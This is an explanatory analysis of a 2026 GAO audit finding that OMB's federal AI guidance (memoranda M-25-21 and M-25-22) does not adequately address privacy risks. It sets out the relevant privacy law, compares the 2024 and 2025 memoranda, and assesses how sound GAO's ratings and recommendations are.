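# The GAO's 2026 Finding That OMB's AI Guidance Falls Short on Privacy Risks

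## What happened, and who are GAO and OMB?

On 26 March 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the government protects people's privacy when it uses AI. GAO found that the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) AI guidance for federal agencies does not specify the kinds of privacy risk they should consider. It also found that the guidance fully addresses only two of ten "privacy challenges" and partly addresses the other eight. GAO uses this term for the obstacles agencies face when they try to use AI while limiting privacy risks.

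GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks. It also recommended that OMB either issue guidance on the eight remaining challenges or help agencies share what they already know about them. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

The information at stake is personally identifiable information (PII), which agencies hold in large amounts because they cannot run health insurance or student loans without it. OMB's definition, which the US military health system reproduces in *What is Personally Identifiable Information (PII)?* (2021), covers any information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other information that can be linked to that person. A Social Security number can identify someone by itself, while a date of birth may do so only when combined with details such as a place of birth and a mother's maiden name. Data that identify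 no one today can therefore become PII when somebody publishes another dataset that can be linked to them. OMB warned agencies about this "mosaic effect" in 2013, as Congressional Research Service analyst Stuessy (2023) recounts in *The Privacy Act of 1974*.

### An auditor that advises and an office that directs

GAO belongs to the legislative branch. It examines how agencies spend public money and, in the words of GAO (2019), "advises lawmakers and agency heads". Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, which GAO counts among the main guarantees of its independence. GAO says Congress does not tell it what to find, though Congress mandates or requests almost all of its work. GAO carried out the privacy audit, however, on the Comptroller General's own authority. It addressed the result to six members of Congress, including three ranking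 members (the senior minority-party members of their committees).

GAO can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order OMB to make them. GAO lists each recommendation on its website as "open" until it has confirmed what the agency did about it.

OMB can give such orders to agencies. It is the largest component of the Executive Office of the President and reports directly to the President. One of its branches, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, develops federal privacy policy and assists and oversees the agencies that carry it out, according to the Federal Privacy Council's *OMB Guidance*. Congress gave OMB this authority in several statutes, including the Privacy Act of 1974 and the E-Government Act of 2002. OMB uses it mostly through memoranda, which executive agencies must follow, and circulars, which set standing policy. The council's list of OMB's privacy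 guidance runs from July 1975 to November 2025 and includes the two AI memoranda at issue here. GAO therefore directed its recommendations to OMB, the one office that could act on them for the whole executive branch.

### The privacy rules that already bind agencies

Federal privacy rules already existed when OMB wrote its AI guidance. The oldest, the Privacy Act, was also a response to a new technology. In the 1960s and 1970s federal agencies built computerised data banks, in which two congressional committees counted more than 1¼ billion records on US residents. Watergate then showed what an administration might do with secret files. A 1973 advisory report to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair practice: the government should keep no secret record systems, people should be able to see and correct their records, and an agency that collected information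 for one purpose should not use it for another without consent. Congress made the code law through the Privacy Act at the end of 1974.

Under the act, an agency may not disclose a person's record without their written consent unless an exception applies. The agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order. The act protects living US citizens and lawful permanent residents. It generally does not apply to Congress, the courts or state governments.

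Almost all of these duties apply only to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier assigned to that person, such as a number, fingerprint or photograph. The agency must actually retrieve records this way; being able to is not enough. The Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a woman's unusual tattoo. If an agency looks up the photograph only under the name of the company that did the tattooing, it is outside any system of records, even if her name is in the same file. This test suits filing cabinets and databases with a lookup key, but it is much less clear how it applies to software that can find a person from a loose description, or that learns patterns from thousands of files without looking anyone up.

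For each system of records, the agency must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice describes the categories of people and records the system covers, how the agency stores and controls the records, how people can see and contest their own records, and to whom the agency may pass records as a "routine use".

The Privacy Act defines a "routine use" as the use of a disclosed record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected" (Department of Justice, *The Privacy Act of 1974*). The term misleads most people because it doesn't refer to an agency's everyday work. It covers disclosure outside the agency, as Barnes and Bernstein (2026) explain in *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*. For example, an agency may send staff data to a contractor that runs its payroll, and Medicare may send records to the Department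 of Justice so that prosecutors can pursue fraud.

To create a routine use, an agency must publish who will receive the records and why, report the change to OMB and Congress, and wait 30 days for public comment. It must consider the comments but doesn't have to answer them. It also doesn't have to write to the people whose data it already holds, so they have to read the *Federal Register* to find out where their records now go. Congress didn't define "compatible", and agencies, OMB and the courts have argued over its meaning since. Stuessy notes that the Department of Justice describes the routine use provision as one of the most controversial in the act.

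Routine use is one of thirteen exceptions to the consent rule (older summaries count twelve). The experts GAO consulted worried that agencies could rely on it to feed data into AI far more broadly than anyone intended. The worry is reasonable, but GAO muddles the law a little by calling routine use an "exemption" and attaching a footnote about subsections (j) and (k) of the act. Those subsections let agencies exempt whole systems of records, such as criminal investigation files, from parts of the law.

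The experts' worry also leaves out a separate exception that may be the larger opening. It lets an agency share records among its own staff when they need them for their duties. Barnes and Bernstein point out that these duties do not have to be compatible with the reason for collecting the data, and that the agency does not have to announce the sharing. "Agency" here means the whole department, so the Department of Homeland Security and its border service count as one agency. A department that runs an AI tool on its own files, for its own staff, may therefore never need a routine use. An agency must still revise its public notice if it changes its purpose for maintaining a system, which provides some check.

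Recent lawsuits suggest how broadly courts might read the need-to-know exception. In 2025 unions and other groups sued to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House modernisation team, out of databases at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and elsewhere. Agencies replied that these people were now agency employees whose broad duties required broad access. Some district judges sided with the plaintiffs, but in August 2025 a federal appeals panel doubted that they could defeat the need-to-know argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025). These rulings were preliminary. The Privacy Act's remedies are weak in any case. A person whose records an agency unlawfully discloses can win damages of at least $1,000, but only by proving actual harm and intentional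 or wilful conduct, and the act gives courts no power to order such disclosures to stop.

The second statute works earlier in the process. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, whose text the Electronic Privacy Information Center reproduces in *E-Government Act of 2002*, obliges an agency to carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information in identifiable form. The same duty arises before an agency uses technology to put the same questions to ten or more people and collect identifiable answers. In the PIA the agency sets out:

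- what information it will collect, and why
- how it intends to use the information and with whom it will share it
- what notice people will receive and what chance they will have to consent
- how it will secure the information
- whether it is creating a system of records

Information is in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer a person's identity from it, directly or indirectly. This definition covers more than the Privacy Act does, because it applies no matter how the agency looks up the information. In 2003, OMB also told agencies to update a privacy impact assessment (PIA) when a change creates new privacy risks, such as when they merge databases or make anonymous information identifiable. An AI project can easily do either, but agencies are unsure how to write a PIA for one.

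OMB's main privacy policy under these statutes is Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, which it revised in July 2016. The law firm Hunton noted in *OMB Updates Federal Information Management Policies* that the appendix on managing personally identifiable information was completely new. In that appendix, OMB requires every agency to run an agency-wide privacy programme. OMB presented the revision as a shift from checklist compliance to continuous risk management, which is close to what GAO now wants for AI.

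Each agency must also have a senior agency official for privacy to lead that programme. OMB first asked agencies to designate these officials in 2005, and in 2016 it said they should rank at about the level of a deputy assistant secretary and have real authority over privacy decisions. OMB did not forbid agencies to give the job to their chief information officer, who may also be trying to get new technology running. The officials from 25 agencies sit on the Federal Privacy Council, which President Obama created by executive order in February 2016 to share good practice and recommend policy to OMB. GAO suggested the council as one way for OMB to share what is known about AI risks.

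All of these rules apply when an agency uses AI on personal information, although most of them don't mention AI. An agency that buys a chatbot which stores people's questions under their names has the same basic duties as one that buys a database. But when GAO surveyed 24 large agencies for a 2022 report, privacy officials at 20 of them said they found it hard to apply privacy requirements to new technologies, including AI. Thirteen of the 20 blamed missing federal guidance or a lack of knowledge and expertise. The office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026), one of the six members of Congress to whom GAO addressed its audit, argued in a February 2026 report that the people who wrote the Privacy Act could not have designed a law capable of handling AI.

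The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. Congress has instead passed separate laws, including one for health records held by insurers and care providers, another for student records, and the Privacy Act for federal agencies. State privacy laws vary. GAO urged Congress in 2013 to strengthen the framework for consumer privacy, but as of March 2026 Congress had not done so. As a result, much depends on OMB's guidance to agencies.

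### From Executive Order 14110 to the April 2025 memoranda

OMB's instructions on AI have changed with the presidency. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which gave three agencies privacy tasks. OMB had to ask the public how PIAs could better address risks that AI makes worse, which it did in January 2024. The National Science Foundation had to fund a research network on privacy technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. OMB also issued two memoranda in 2024, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it.

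President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the rescission did not address what agencies had already done under the order. The 2024 memoranda therefore stayed in effect for the moment. Three days later the President signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise both memoranda to fit a new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, 2025).

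OMB issued the replacements on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slowness in adopting AI and said the new policies would increase public trust.

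The policy changed during GAO's audit, which had begun in July 2024 with the aim of checking whether agencies were meeting the privacy requirements of Biden's order. GAO convened its panel of 12 experts on 13–15 January 2025, and the order was revoked five days after the panel closed. GAO then compared the new memoranda, and three other OMB documents they refer to, with the panel's list of risks and challenges. The experts had drawn up that list eleven weeks before OMB issued the memoranda.

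## What does OMB's AI guidance require on privacy?

OMB's memorandum on using AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), mainly tells agencies to use more of it. They are to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", remove unnecessary requirements and deploy AI quickly, but they must do so "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Three pages of policy set out these aims, and a 22-page appendix contains the detailed duties.

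OMB's M-25-21 adds to the privacy statutes and to OMB's older, more general policies, which still apply. It leaves aside "general issues related to Federal information and information systems", but sets a few duties that cover nearly all AI and stricter ones for "high-impact" AI. Some of its clauses are requirements ("must") and others only recommendations ("should"), a difference that is important for privacy.

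### Privacy duties for all AI

By 2 July 2025, each of the 24 large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had to convene an AI governance board chaired by its deputy secretary. Smaller agencies don't need a board. OMB requires "appropriate representation" on the board from the offices responsible for privacy, IT, budget, legal counsel and other areas. It doesn't name the senior agency official for privacy as a member, and it doesn't give the privacy representative the power to block a project.

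Every agency had until 29 December 2025 to review its internal policies on IT infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and privacy, and to update them where necessary. OMB lists examples of what to cover for IT, data and cybersecurity, such as software tools, data inventories and continuous monitoring, but gives none for privacy. An agency could meet the deadline by reviewing its privacy policy and deciding that it needed no changes. The same paragraph of the guidance also says that agencies should aim, where possible, to use models "built with less data", an idea that privacy specialists would recognise.

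OMB also wants agencies to make more of their data available to AI. Large agencies had to publish AI strategies by 30 September 2025, and in a footnote to its instructions for these strategies, OMB asks them to "maximize appropriate access to and sharing of" their data, including data that third parties manage for them. The word "appropriate" allows for the Privacy Act's limits, but OMB doesn't explain how to weigh wider sharing against privacy. Such guidance would have helped, since the need-to-know exception already allows a department to share records widely among its own staff.

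M-25-21's guidance on contracts is only advisory. It recommends terms that stop a vendor from using agency data to "train or improve the functionality of the vendor's commercial offerings" without the agency's express permission. Without such terms, a company could, for example, use letters from people applying for benefits to build a product it sells to others. M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, uses firmer wording.

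### The stricter rules for high-impact AI

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in any of six areas. One is civil rights, civil liberties or privacy. The others are access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets, which include sensitive and classified information.

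This test depends on the decision, regardless of the data involved. Suppose an agency uses one model to decide disability claims and another to summarise the same medical files for its staff. Either model might leak the files, but only the one that decides claims clearly falls under the stricter rules. Human sign-off does not take an AI system out of the definition. But OMB says AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result, and it leaves each agency to judge which systems those are.

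OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use, again provided that it serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. Many of these uses depend on large amounts of personal data:

- in law enforcement, biometric identification such as facial recognition, social media monitoring, location tracking and risk assessments of individuals
- biometric searches that compare one person with many in publicly accessible places
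- risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay in the United States
- decisions about benefits, and the detection of benefit fraud
- medical diagnosis and treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance
- the hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal of federal staff

An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing why the use does not meet the definition and notify the chief AI officer, the executive each agency must appoint to promote and oversee its AI. The agency must publish a summary of the determination, and OMB can ask to see the original. Agencies have some discretion in applying the definition. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM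 memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they apply seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. An agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- complete an AI impact assessment
- monitor the AI for changes and harmful effects
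- train the people who operate it
- ensure human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Of the requirements in OMB's guidance, only those for impact assessments and monitoring mention privacy. When monitoring AI, agencies must look for several kinds of effects, including those that may violate privacy law. OMB doesn't ask agencies to test whether a model reveals personal data before they deploy it.

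The AI impact assessment has seven parts, and the one on potential impacts covers privacy. In it, the agency must document how the AI could affect "the privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties of the public" and how it plans to reduce any harm it expects. It should refer to PIAs "if relevant". In another part, the agency summarises the data behind the AI, including how they were collected and prepared. OMB asks whether these data suit the AI's purpose and whether they include information about classes protected by discrimination law, but not whether they contain PII or whether the agency may lawfully reuse them. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI must check the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it, but neither has to be a privacy specialist.

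The AI impact assessment doesn't replace the PIA, because the need for a PIA depends on the information a system handles, while the need for an AI impact assessment depends on the decisions based on the system's output. A chatbot that stores people's questions under their names would need a PIA, but probably not an AI impact assessment unless the agency based decisions on its answers.

The guidance allows several exceptions to the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of them for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, so far as law and policy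 allow.

Pilots are exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. When possible, people must also be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. OMB sets no maximum size or duration for pilots, which weakens privacy protection because a pilot that uses real case files can expose them just as a finished system can.

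M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, which other policies govern. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their other AI, though OMB encourages them to adopt those practices.

### What Section 7 leaves out

In Section 7 of M-25-21, OMB defines "risks from the use of AI" as risks to the efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness or lawfulness of a decision or action. It lists seven factors that can contribute to these risks, including inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, the use of AI for unsuitable tasks, and deliberate attempts to fool it. All seven concern bad decisions and actions rather than the exposure of personal data.

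OMB writes that the definition "does not include all risks associated with AI". It excludes, for example, risks to "the privacy, security, and confidentiality of the data used to train AI" and of the data agencies feed into a model. Personal information enters an AI system mainly through training data and inputs, so the exclusion covers much of what a privacy official would worry about. GAO faulted OMB for not specifying privacy risks, and Section 7 was the obvious place to do so.

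OMB can fairly reply that it is only defining a term, that it acknowledges the data risks, and that the Privacy Act and Circular A-130 already protect the data. But those older rules offer little guidance on how a model might expose the people in its data.

OMB is inconsistent about what counts as a risk from the use of AI. In its instructions on AI strategies, it tells large agencies to plan for such risks, "including risks related to information security and privacy", but it defines the term more narrowly in Section 7.

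Section 2(b)(iii) is even harder to reconcile with the exclusion. In it, OMB warns that AI models "may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them" and advises agencies to assess the risk. Models can retain fragments of their training records, and a user may be able to extract them. OMB adds in footnote 17 that the risk varies by model and that agencies should not assume a model carries the same privacy risks as its data. A model may carry less risk because it retains little about any one person, or more because it lets a user infer facts that no single record contains.

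OMB warned agencies about the problem, but in a passage on sharing data and AI assets, well away from the rules for high-impact AI. It suggested no method for assessing the risk. An agency could carry out all seven minimum practices without acting on the warning.

### Buying AI under M-25-22

OMB's guidance is more concrete about privacy when agencies buy AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts only if an agency renews or extends them after that date.

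The main privacy clause applies whenever an AI system or service will handle PII, whether the agency buys the system or a contractor uses it. The agency must have policies, processes and contract terms that ensure compliance with privacy law and policy. It must also involve its senior agency official for privacy early and throughout, including in the planning before a solicitation. This may be the most useful privacy duty in either memorandum, because an official who sees a purchase at the planning stage can still change what the agency asks for. (Readers may have trouble finding the clause. In its list of contract terms OMB cites Section 3(c) for privacy, which in the printed text is the instruction to buy American AI.)

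OMB also limits what vendors may do with agency data. Agencies' procurement processes should ensure that a vendor collects and keeps agency information only when "reasonably necessary" for the purposes of the contract. They should also ensure that contracts "permanently prohibit" the use of non-public agency data, and of the AI's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must write contract terms that match these processes. The ban goes further than the advice in M-25-21 because it covers outputs and continues after the contract ends. However, OMB does not say what an agency should check before consenting. The ban also doesn't cover a model that a vendor trains on agency data for the agency's own use, and such a model could reveal one person's file to any employee who can query it.

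Agencies must consider privacy risks throughout a purchase and mitigate them "as appropriate", then watch for new risks after the contract is awarded. OMB excludes common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text, unless staff use the product mainly for its AI. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice. Staff type a lot of personal information into word processors, so the exclusion for embedded AI is likely to matter more as vendors add AI to office software.

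M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as AI that serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". The wording in M-25-22 is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. M-25-22 refers back to M-25-21 for the meaning, so the broader wording should prevail, but a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 might leave out high-impact systems.

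### What OMB kept and dropped from 2024

On privacy, OMB's 2025 memoranda keep more of the previous administration's text than the White House's *Fact Sheet* suggests when it says they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction." The Section 7 exclusion, for example, appears word for word among the definitions in M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both administrations therefore left these risks out, so the omission can't be blamed on the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI.

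In 2024, OMB at least explained that it had limited M-24-10 to the risks of relying on AI outputs and left out problems that arise with any software. That reasoning works for a stolen database but less well for a model that leaks its training data, because ordinary software isn't trained on people's records.

M-24-10 set out two categories of AI that needed extra care, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which OMB merged into a single "high-impact" category in 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the text of M-24-18 in its entry *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024). The table compares the main privacy provisions.

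| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of training data and inputs | Outside the definition of AI risk | Outside it, in the same words |
| Models that reveal their training data | Agencies should analyse the specific model before sharing or releasing it | Agencies should assess the risk; no method given |
| Privacy in the AI impact assessment | Not named | Named, with a reference to PIAs |
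| Opting out of AI decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Notice to people whom an AI decision harms | Required for rights-impacting AI | No requirement |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt, on conditions |
| Ban on vendors training on agency data | A best practice | Agency processes should ensure it |
| Privacy official's role in purchases | AI purchases generally | AI purchases that involve PII |
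| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Agencies should consider them when judging bids | Not mentioned |

OMB's 2025 guidance improves on the 2024 version in some places. The impact assessment now explicitly covers privacy, and the ban on vendors training AI on agency data is firmer. It is less clear whether the warning about models revealing their training data has improved. In 2024, OMB told agencies to analyse the specific model, but only when they were deciding whether to share or release it. The 2025 wording is vaguer about what agencies should do, but less tied to decisions about sharing or release.

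Other changes weaken the gain in the impact assessment. M-24-10 said agencies "must identify additional context-specific risks" and gave privacy as one example, but M-25-21 only encourages them to do so and gives no examples. M-25-21 also drops an instruction to defend AI against attacks specific to the technology, along with references to two published catalogues of such attacks.

The people whose data agencies use lost more. Under M-25-21, they may be able to appeal a decision made with AI, but OMB no longer requires the agency to tell them that AI was involved, which makes it much harder to appeal. The only remaining opt-out is in pilots, where the other safeguards apply only as far as practicable.

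OMB also narrowed its treatment of surveillance. The 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI included protection from "unlawful surveillance", and the categories presumed to be rights-impacting included AI that detects emotions or monitors students, public housing tenants or workers. The 2025 text omits all of these. The presumption used to cover AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but it now covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision or action. An influential tool with a supporting role may therefore never be reviewed.

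For purchases, the most important loss may be the broader role of privacy officials. M-24-18 brought them into AI purchases generally, citing "increased privacy risks" from the development, training, acquisition and use of AI. M-25-22 brings them in only when a purchase involves PII, so someone else must first decide whether it does, which the mosaic effect makes difficult.

AGORA's copy of M-24-18 also contains detailed safeguards for biometric systems, a clause under which vendors would report serious AI incidents within about 72 hours, and advice to ask vendors whether they had tested for "Data Privacy Risks". M-25-22 contains none of these, although OMB promised in it to write "playbooks" on biometrics and generative AI.

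### The December 2025 memorandum

OMB issued further guidance on AI purchases on 11 December 2025. That memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), has no privacy provision. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and requires agencies to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

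M-26-04 could still help with privacy indirectly. Agencies must ask vendors for model, system or data cards, which often summarize how a developer trained a model and what risks it found. OMB allows agencies to use these disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. A privacy official could ask for privacy to be one of those criteria, though M-26-04 does not require vendors to cover privacy in the cards.

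## What did GAO find, and is its assessment sound?

GAO compared OMB's guidance with a list of privacy problems and found gaps in most of it. That broad finding is sound. The individual ratings are less reliable, mainly because GAO gave OMB credit for general text about AI that has little to do with privacy. The audit also can't show how much the gaps matter in practice, since GAO did not examine how agencies protect personal data.

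### How GAO ran the audit

To choose its panel, GAO started with a list of experts from an earlier study of generative AI and added names from previous panels and its own staff. It sorted the candidates into three areas of expertise: tools that protect personal data, the management of AI that uses such data, and policy and law. It then picked three people each from federal agencies, academia, non-governmental organisations and private industry. The panel included the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Among the other members, Barbara Cosgrove was the chief privacy officer of the software company Workday, and Deirdre Mulligan was a senior technology official at the White House. GAO asked all 12 about conflicts of interest, and none reported any that would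 affect their participation.

The experts met by video on 13–15 January 2025. GAO's analysts then used the transcripts to summarize the discussion as lists of 10 privacy risks and 13 privacy challenges. GAO doesn't report how many experts supported each item, which items they thought most serious or where they disagreed. It cautions that others with similar expertise might hold different views.

GAO set aside three of the 13 challenges because it thought nobody could reasonably expect OMB to address them in guidance. The three were gaps in the law, slow legislation, and "privacy skepticism", the belief that privacy is unattainable and so not worth building protections for. OMB can propose laws to Congress but can't pass them.

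GAO was mostly fair to exclude gaps in the law from its assessment, but it excluded a little too much. It classified the experts' worry about routine use as a gap in the law, although it notes that agencies and OMB often have discretion over what qualifies as a routine use. OMB could advise agencies on when a routine use may cover AI. Because GAO excluded the whole category, it did not assess whether OMB had done so.

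GAO compared the remaining ten challenges with five OMB documents: M-25-21, M-25-22, Circular A-130, M-25-05 (a 2025 memorandum on open government data) and M-19-23 (a 2019 memorandum on how agencies plan and staff their evidence-gathering). GAO rated a challenge "fully addressed" if the guidance covered all its components, "partially addressed" if it covered some, and "not addressed" if it covered none. Two analysts reviewed the guidance to reach agreement on each rating. GAO also sent OMB its preliminary ratings so that OMB could point out anything the analysts had missed, but by January 2026 OMB had not named any other document.

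GAO gave the ratings, though some press coverage suggests that the panel did. FedScoop reported in *OMB’s AI guidance falls short on privacy, watchdog says* that the panelists "found that OMB guidance only fully addressed two" of the challenges. They could not have found this, because they met before OMB wrote the memoranda. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where panelist Mackenzie Arnold works, correctly states in *Mackenzie Arnold Participates in GAO Panel on AI Privacy Risks* (2026) that the experts identified risks and challenges and GAO made the recommendations.

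### What GAO found

GAO rated no challenge as "not addressed". The table gives GAO's reasons for the two full ratings and the eight partial ones.

| Challenge | Rating | What GAO gave OMB credit for | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills of the federal workforce | Full | Staff should learn to use AI responsibly; agencies should recruit and train technical talent | Nothing |
| Scaling up AI with privacy protections | Full | Agencies should fund privacy, among other areas, as they expand AI, and reuse existing tools | Nothing |
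| Auditing and evaluating models with sensitive information | Partial | Testing before deployment; AI impact assessments; a warning that disclosure risks differ by model | How to avoid exposing sensitive data during the evaluation |
| Disentangling sensitive data from products | Partial | Plans to track and audit the datasets used for AI | How to store data so that agencies can separate the sensitive part |
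| Best practices for reducing privacy risks | Partial | Privacy duties when agencies buy AI or contractors use it | Clear rules and norms for AI that agencies build themselves |
| Performance metrics and incentives | Partial | Monitoring of purchased AI; contract incentives tied to performance | Measures of how AI affects privacy |
| Public understanding of AI | Partial | Public AI strategies that people can understand | Privacy risks in those strategies; ways to ensure that people understand what they consent to |
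| Technology for protecting privacy | Partial | Access to computing power and software tools | Tools that protect sensitive data, such as differential privacy |
| Transparency about the use of sensitive data | Partial | Public AI strategies that cover the management of privacy risks | How to account for AI in PIAs |
| Tradeoffs between performance and privacy | Partial | Testing of purchased AI; performance-based contracts | What to consider when privacy protections reduce performance |

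Some of these gaps would leave an agency to weigh privacy against accuracy on its own. Suppose it wants to test whether a model assesses disability claims accurately. It may have to use real medical files, and the test could expose them. If it removes the most intimate details first, the model may perform worse, because those details often improve its predictions. OMB requires the test but doesn't explain how to protect the files or how much accuracy an agency may give up to do so.

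The lack of metrics may matter most, because without them an agency can't tell whether it has closed any of the other gaps. According to GAO, the experts said that even organisations with privacy protections often can't measure how well those protections work.

For the ten risks, GAO checked whether OMB's guidance specified the types of privacy risk that agencies should consider when they update their AI policies, rather than rating OMB on each risk. It concluded that the guidance did not specify them. GAO argued that AI differs from ordinary software in ways that make its failures hard to spot, so agencies new to it may not know what to look for. A list of known risks would help them see which ones a particular use raises and write better impact assessments.

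### What GAO recommended

With its first recommendation, for examples of known privacy risks, GAO wanted to help agencies update their policies. The second is that OMB's director "facilitate additional information sharing or issue government-wide guidance" on eight subjects, one for each partially addressed challenge:

- privacy in the evaluation and auditing of models that contain sensitive information
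- data storage that lets agencies separate out sensitive data
- clear privacy rules, norms and best practices for AI that agencies develop internally
- metrics for assessing AI's effects on privacy
- ways to ensure that people who interact with an agency's AI understand what they are consenting to
- technological tools that protect sensitive data
- AI-specific considerations in PIAs, including how to tell the public what part PII plays
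- possible tradeoffs between privacy and performance

These are modest requests. The first is only for examples, and OMB could satisfy the second without writing any rules. GAO suggests agencies could share what they know through the Federal Privacy Council, the Chief AI Officer Council (which OMB chairs), or training.

The recommendations came late, however. The deadline for updating agency policies passed three months before GAO published its report, and the deadline for applying the minimum practices to high-impact AI fell eight days after. Agencies had to do the first round of work without new examples of privacy risks, though such examples could still help with later revisions and with assessing individual systems.

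GAO asked OMB why it had not addressed the eight challenges more fully and whether it planned to specify types of privacy risk. OMB provided no comments or documents in reply, so GAO's report contains no defence of the guidance by OMB. The documents themselves still suggest several possible objections to GAO's assessment.

### Are the ratings too generous?

GAO's expert panel met before the 2025 memoranda existed, which is a fairly small flaw. GAO asked the experts what privacy risks arise when organisations use AI and what makes them hard to prevent. Their answers don't depend on which memorandum is in force, and GAO later compared them with the new text.

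But because GAO didn't go back to the panel, the experts never had a chance to say whether, for example, involving privacy officials early in AI purchases would meet their concerns. Fourteen months also passed between the meeting and the report. That is a long time in AI, and GAO itself lists the difficulty of writing laws that keep up with the technology as a challenge.

A bigger problem is that OMB earns a "partially addressed" rating whether it deals with one component of a challenge or all but one. GAO doesn't list the components, so readers can't check how many OMB addressed.

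GAO gave OMB a partial rating on best practices because OMB's guidance specifically requires agencies to involve senior privacy officials early in AI purchases. It gave the same rating on privacy technology because the guidance tells agencies to give AI developers adequate computing power and software, which developers need just as much for an AI system with no privacy protection.

The same is true of three other partial ratings. In all four cases, GAO itself made the connection to privacy. For disentangling sensitive data, GAO gave OMB credit for text on data quality and tracking. For public understanding, it relied on general AI training for federal staff and on strategies that explain the benefits of AI. For tradeoffs, it cited performance testing and said this could "potentially" help agencies weigh performance against privacy.

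The two full ratings are open to the same criticism. On workforce skills, OMB says staff should have a basic knowledge of responsible AI use and strongly encourages agencies to recruit technical talent. The workforce section doesn't mention privacy, although the challenge was to find people who can use AI while limiting privacy risks. In OMB's favour, though GAO did not cite this, its definition of AI-enabling roles includes "privacy officials", so its advice to train people in those roles does cover them.

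GAO also relied on the AI Training Act, a 2022 law that requires OMB to train procurement staff in the risks of AI, including risks to privacy. The requirement doesn't cover the engineers and programme managers who build and run AI systems. GAO said the guidance should help "if effectively implemented", and noted in a footnote that six agencies had recently reported trouble attracting and developing experts in generative AI. A full rating therefore means that OMB has given relevant instructions, but agencies may still lack the skills to carry them out.

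GAO's full rating for scaling is harder to defend. The experts worried that privacy protections that work for one dataset may not work across many. OMB names privacy as one of nine areas that agencies should fund as they "accelerate and scale AI adoption". It also tells them to reuse existing governance tools and processes "to avoid the creation of additional bureaucracy", a purpose that GAO left out of its paraphrase. Neither instruction explains how to make privacy protections work at scale. GAO marked OMB down on privacy technology for failing to name specific tools, and it could have asked for the same detail here.

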